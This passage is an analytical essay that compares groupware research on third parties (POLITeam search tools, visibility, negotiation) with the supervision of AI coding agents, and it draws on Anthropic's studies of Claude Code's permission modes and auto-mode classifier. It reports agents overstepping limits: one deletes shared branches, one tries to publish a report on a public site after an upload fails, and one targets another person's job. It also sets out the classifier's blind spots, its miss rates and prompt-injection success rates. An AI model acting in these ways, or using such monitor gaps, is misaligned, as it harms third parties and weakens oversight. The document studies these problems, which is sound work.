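Responsibility was clearer in groupware because a person, though not always the user, had chosen each connection. Wulf (1999), in *Let's See Your Search-Tool!*, reports that users in a political administration had considerable trouble understanding search tools that someone else had assembled, but they could ask whoever had done it. In the budget example, the model, not a person, chose to take the file from the mailbox, and that choice caused the error. An administrator had installed two useful servers, their developers had supplied tools that work, and the manager had made a reasonable request. Any of them might have prevented the error. A log would show which file the agent sent, but not necessarily why it looked in the mailbox first.

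Decisions are harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so anything the first agent made up appears to have the user's authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check at the moment of delegation, because the software can still distinguish the agent's own idea from the user's request at that point.

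### From approving every step to approving none

The most detailed evidence on supervision concerns Claude Code, whose users can choose how much to approve themselves.

| Permission mode | What happens before a risky action |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file |
| Auto mode | A classifier, which is a model that judges proposed actions, blocks the action or lets it run |
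| Bypass permissions | Nothing; the action runs |

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has comparable modes called Auto-review and Full Access. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The practical reason, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, is that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

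Auto mode works as follows:

1. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later.
2. The classifier examines most other actions, including commands, web requests and calls to external tools. A quick first pass tends towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
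4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. This protects it from prompt injections in those results but also hides how data got from one tool to the next. In Anthropic's example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name of a computing job through a query or made it up. In the budget example, it would receive the agent's call to attach a file, but not the mailbox message that described the file as a draft.

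### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for beginners.

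Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The numbers fit this, but they don't show that users were watching for harm. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In addition, people who disliked working with the agent had probably left long before their 750th session.

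Most turns were short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will follow every step for that long.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%).

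These figures are of little use for studying compositions, because Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sequences. If the agent that revealed a medical appointment had been in the sample, its calendar lookup would have counted as one low-risk action and its e-mail as a separate, probably irreversible one, with nothing in the data to connect them.

By June 2026, many users had relaxed manual mode themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run. Anthropic considers such rules practically the same as allowing everything, since a program can read files, send data and start other programs. A user who writes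 one to save a few clicks may therefore grant capabilities that would be dangerous together. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on.

When Claude Code did ask, users approved 97% of its requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, because careful users would approve the same share if only 3% of requests were bad. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some may have disliked an approach for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, a plan is the closest thing an agent's user has to the groupware diagram, since it shows the steps together before they run. People may be more likely to spot a bad combination in a plan than in a long series of separate requests.

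### An experiment with one dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a harmful step, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

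The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The tester stopped only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. In this test, a person clicking through requests added almost nothing to the classifier. Both allowed the remaining 110 commands.

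The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, nevertheless accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

The main limitation in applying this to compositions is that each command was dangerous by itself. In an unsafe composition, every request may look ordinary, and the reviewer has to remember what the agent read earlier, which is probably harder than spotting an obviously destructive command. On the other hand, someone who sees their own medical appointment in an e-mail is more likely to notice a problem than a tester looking at a stranger's code.

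Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less decisively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the systems didn't flag.

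In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for people who actually check every action.

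### The old branches

Ordinary steps can add up to damage without any attacker, as in one case from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. An employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and deleted them. The employee may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

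Listing, matching and deleting all worked as they should. The harm came from the model passing a list of everyone's branches to a command that can't be undone. Anthropic doesn't report how many branches the agent deleted or whether anybody lost work. The steps belong to one program, the version-control system Git, so the case shows what a model can do by joining ordinary functions, but it doesn't show how plug-ins from different developers interact.

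A case that auto mode stopped is closer to that situation. An agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The drive and the site were separate services, and the agent turned to the site because the upload to the drive had failed. A groupware search tool with a broken component would have stopped working instead of trying another service.

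In a third case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone who knew nothing about the request.

### People who never asked for the search

The designers of POLITeam had also found that software could harm people who weren't using it at the time. Their project adapted a commercial groupware product whose search tool placed a link to each document it found on the searcher's desktop. Kahler (1996), in *Developing Groupware with Evolution and Participation*, describes two consequences. The owner of a document never learned that somebody had searched for it and found it. The links could also lead to an accidental deletion:

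1. A user searches for a folder, and the tool shows a link to a colleague's folder among the results.
2. Deleting a link from the results is harmless, because the original stays where it is. The user gets used to deleting things there.
3. The user opens the colleague's folder from the results and deletes a document inside it.
4. That document may be the original, in which case it disappears for everyone who has the folder on their desktop.

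Searching, linking and deleting each worked as the designers intended, but the project switched off the search tool before introducing the groupware in the ministry. An early replacement searched only the user's own desktop, which protected colleagues but made the tool nearly useless for shared work. A later prototype showed whether each document was on the user's own desktop, on someone else's or in the group's archive.

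Privacy settings alone could not settle such conflicts, because people need to share documents without agreeing to everything that others might do with them. The researchers therefore wanted to strengthen the position of the person whom a function affects, since groupware normally left the decision to whoever started it. They developed three kinds of mechanism, which for the search tool would mean:

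- **Visibility.** The owner of a desktop learns that somebody is searching it.
- **A channel for communication.** The owner can ask why, or object.
- **Intervention.** The owner can stop the search, or the software waits until the two of them agree.

Stiemerling and Cremers (1998) built visibility and negotiation into POLITeam's access control. Access rights could be fixed in advance, but the system could also notify a third person, or start a negotiation with them, when somebody tried to open a document. *Intertwining Perspectives and Negotiation*, by Stahl and Herrmann, describes a related scheme in which the person affected can accept, reject or amend a proposal, or accept it until further notice. Rules determine what happens if nobody answers in time.

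### How well the mechanisms worked

The evaluations give limited support. Kahler's workshop had three participants, who had used POLITeam intensively for about ten weeks. The researchers rebuilt parts of the participants' desktops on computers in two rooms, one for the person searching and one for the person whose desktop was being searched, and prepared five scenarios. The participants began discussing the conflict before they had tried all five. One imagined a boss searching everyone's documents for key words late at night, and stressed the need for private areas.

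This shows that experienced users understand the conflict once they consider both sides, but not whether notices or vetoes would resolve it, because the project had only planned to add them at that point. Stiemerling and Cremers based their access control on scenarios from three organisations and also used scenarios to evaluate it. This is a reasonable way to check that a design fits the cases it was made for, but it is weaker evidence about daily use.

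Visibility has some support from practice. Mark, Fuchs and Sohlenkamp, in *Supporting Groupware Conventions through Contextual Awareness*, found that seeing other people's activity helped users in a government ministry agree on and follow conventions for shared documents. Negotiation has clearer drawbacks. Stahl and Herrmann note that their scheme delays work and was designed for only two people. If five people each independently answer within the time limit 90% of the time, all five will do so in only 59% of cases.

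### What third parties would need from an agent

When an agent is about to delete a colleague's branch, that colleague has much the same interests as someone whose desktop is being searched. Applying POLITeam's mechanisms to agents is an inference, and each mechanism raises new problems.

For visibility, the agent's software must work out whom an action affects. That is easy when a computing job has a registered owner or a meeting has a list of participants, but much harder when a person's details merely appear in a document. People could also get too many notices to read. If ten colleagues each have an agent that touches 20 of someone's files a day, that person would get 200 notices a day and, given the experiment with permission requests, probably wouldn't read them carefully. Notices would probably have to cover only deletions, disclosures and other serious changes.

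A channel for objections needs a person to receive them. If an objection goes to the agent, it becomes text in the model's context, where a dishonest recipient could use it for a prompt injection. It would be safer to let an objection pause the action but not give the agent new instructions, and then have a named person deal with it. The groupware designers didn't have this problem because objections in their systems went to a colleague.

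People have to intervene before the harm is done. A host could hold deletions for a day so that the owner of a branch has time to object, but nobody can veto an e-mail that has already arrived. Waiting for permission would also remove much of the speed that people want from agents. Stahl and Herrmann's answer was to let people keep working on their own version of the material while the group negotiates over the shared one. Coding agents can already work like this. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents prepare finished changes to pricing and promotional pages for engineers to review. This suits work that can wait in a draft, but not a request to move a meeting this afternoon.

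Auto mode gives third parties some protection. Its default rules block changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent didn't create. But if the agent then needs permission, Claude Code asks the user who wanted the action. It doesn't notify the job's owner or give them a chance to object.

### A difference of degree

Even with older tailored software, one person did not always connect the parts and watch the result. Mail filters sorted messages while their owners slept, and trigger-action rules could fire for years after somebody wrote them. One IFTTT user in Cobb and colleagues' study couldn't tell which rule had produced an unwanted post. In the administration that Wulf studied, people used search tools they hadn't assembled and didn't understand.

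This objection is largely right about supervision, but less so about the connections. A mail filter that hides important messages stays in the list of filters, where its owner can find it and switch it off. It also treats the same message the same way each time. When an agent takes a file from the wrong place once, it leaves no such rule to switch off. This difference is smaller where users have their agents run fixed scripts. A detailed log of tool calls may also give users more information than IFTTT users ever had, although it helps only after someone has noticed that something went wrong.

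A stronger objection is that a model can detect a harmful combination and refuse to complete it, which no groupware component could do. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded in about one in a thousand attempts against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, with no additional safeguards. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with full access, 19% of the attacks succeeded, and Auto-review reduced this to just under 6%. Wang and colleagues also found large differences between models in their tests with skills. Users therefore can't assume that every model will refuse, but one that usually does offers protection that the tailoring researchers had no reason to consider.

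Models also ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Nobody has measured how many of these stops came at the right moment, and a model that asks too often would again tire people into clicking through requests.

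Refusal works best when the model can recognise the harm. An injected instruction to send away a password conflicts with the user's request, so the model can compare the two. The agent that deleted the branches was trying to do as the user asked but misjudged how far the request went, so it may not have detected any harmful combination to refuse. For this reason, a second model that reviews the actions separately can help even if the first is well trained. The same difficulty explains why the reviewer still missed 17% of such cases in Anthropic's test.

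Willison responds to the uncertainty by looking for productive ways to run agents without the data or tools that could do harm. The user's choice of parts would then matter more than how closely anyone watches the agent afterwards, although a user who leaves out the mail tool has to send the budget by hand.
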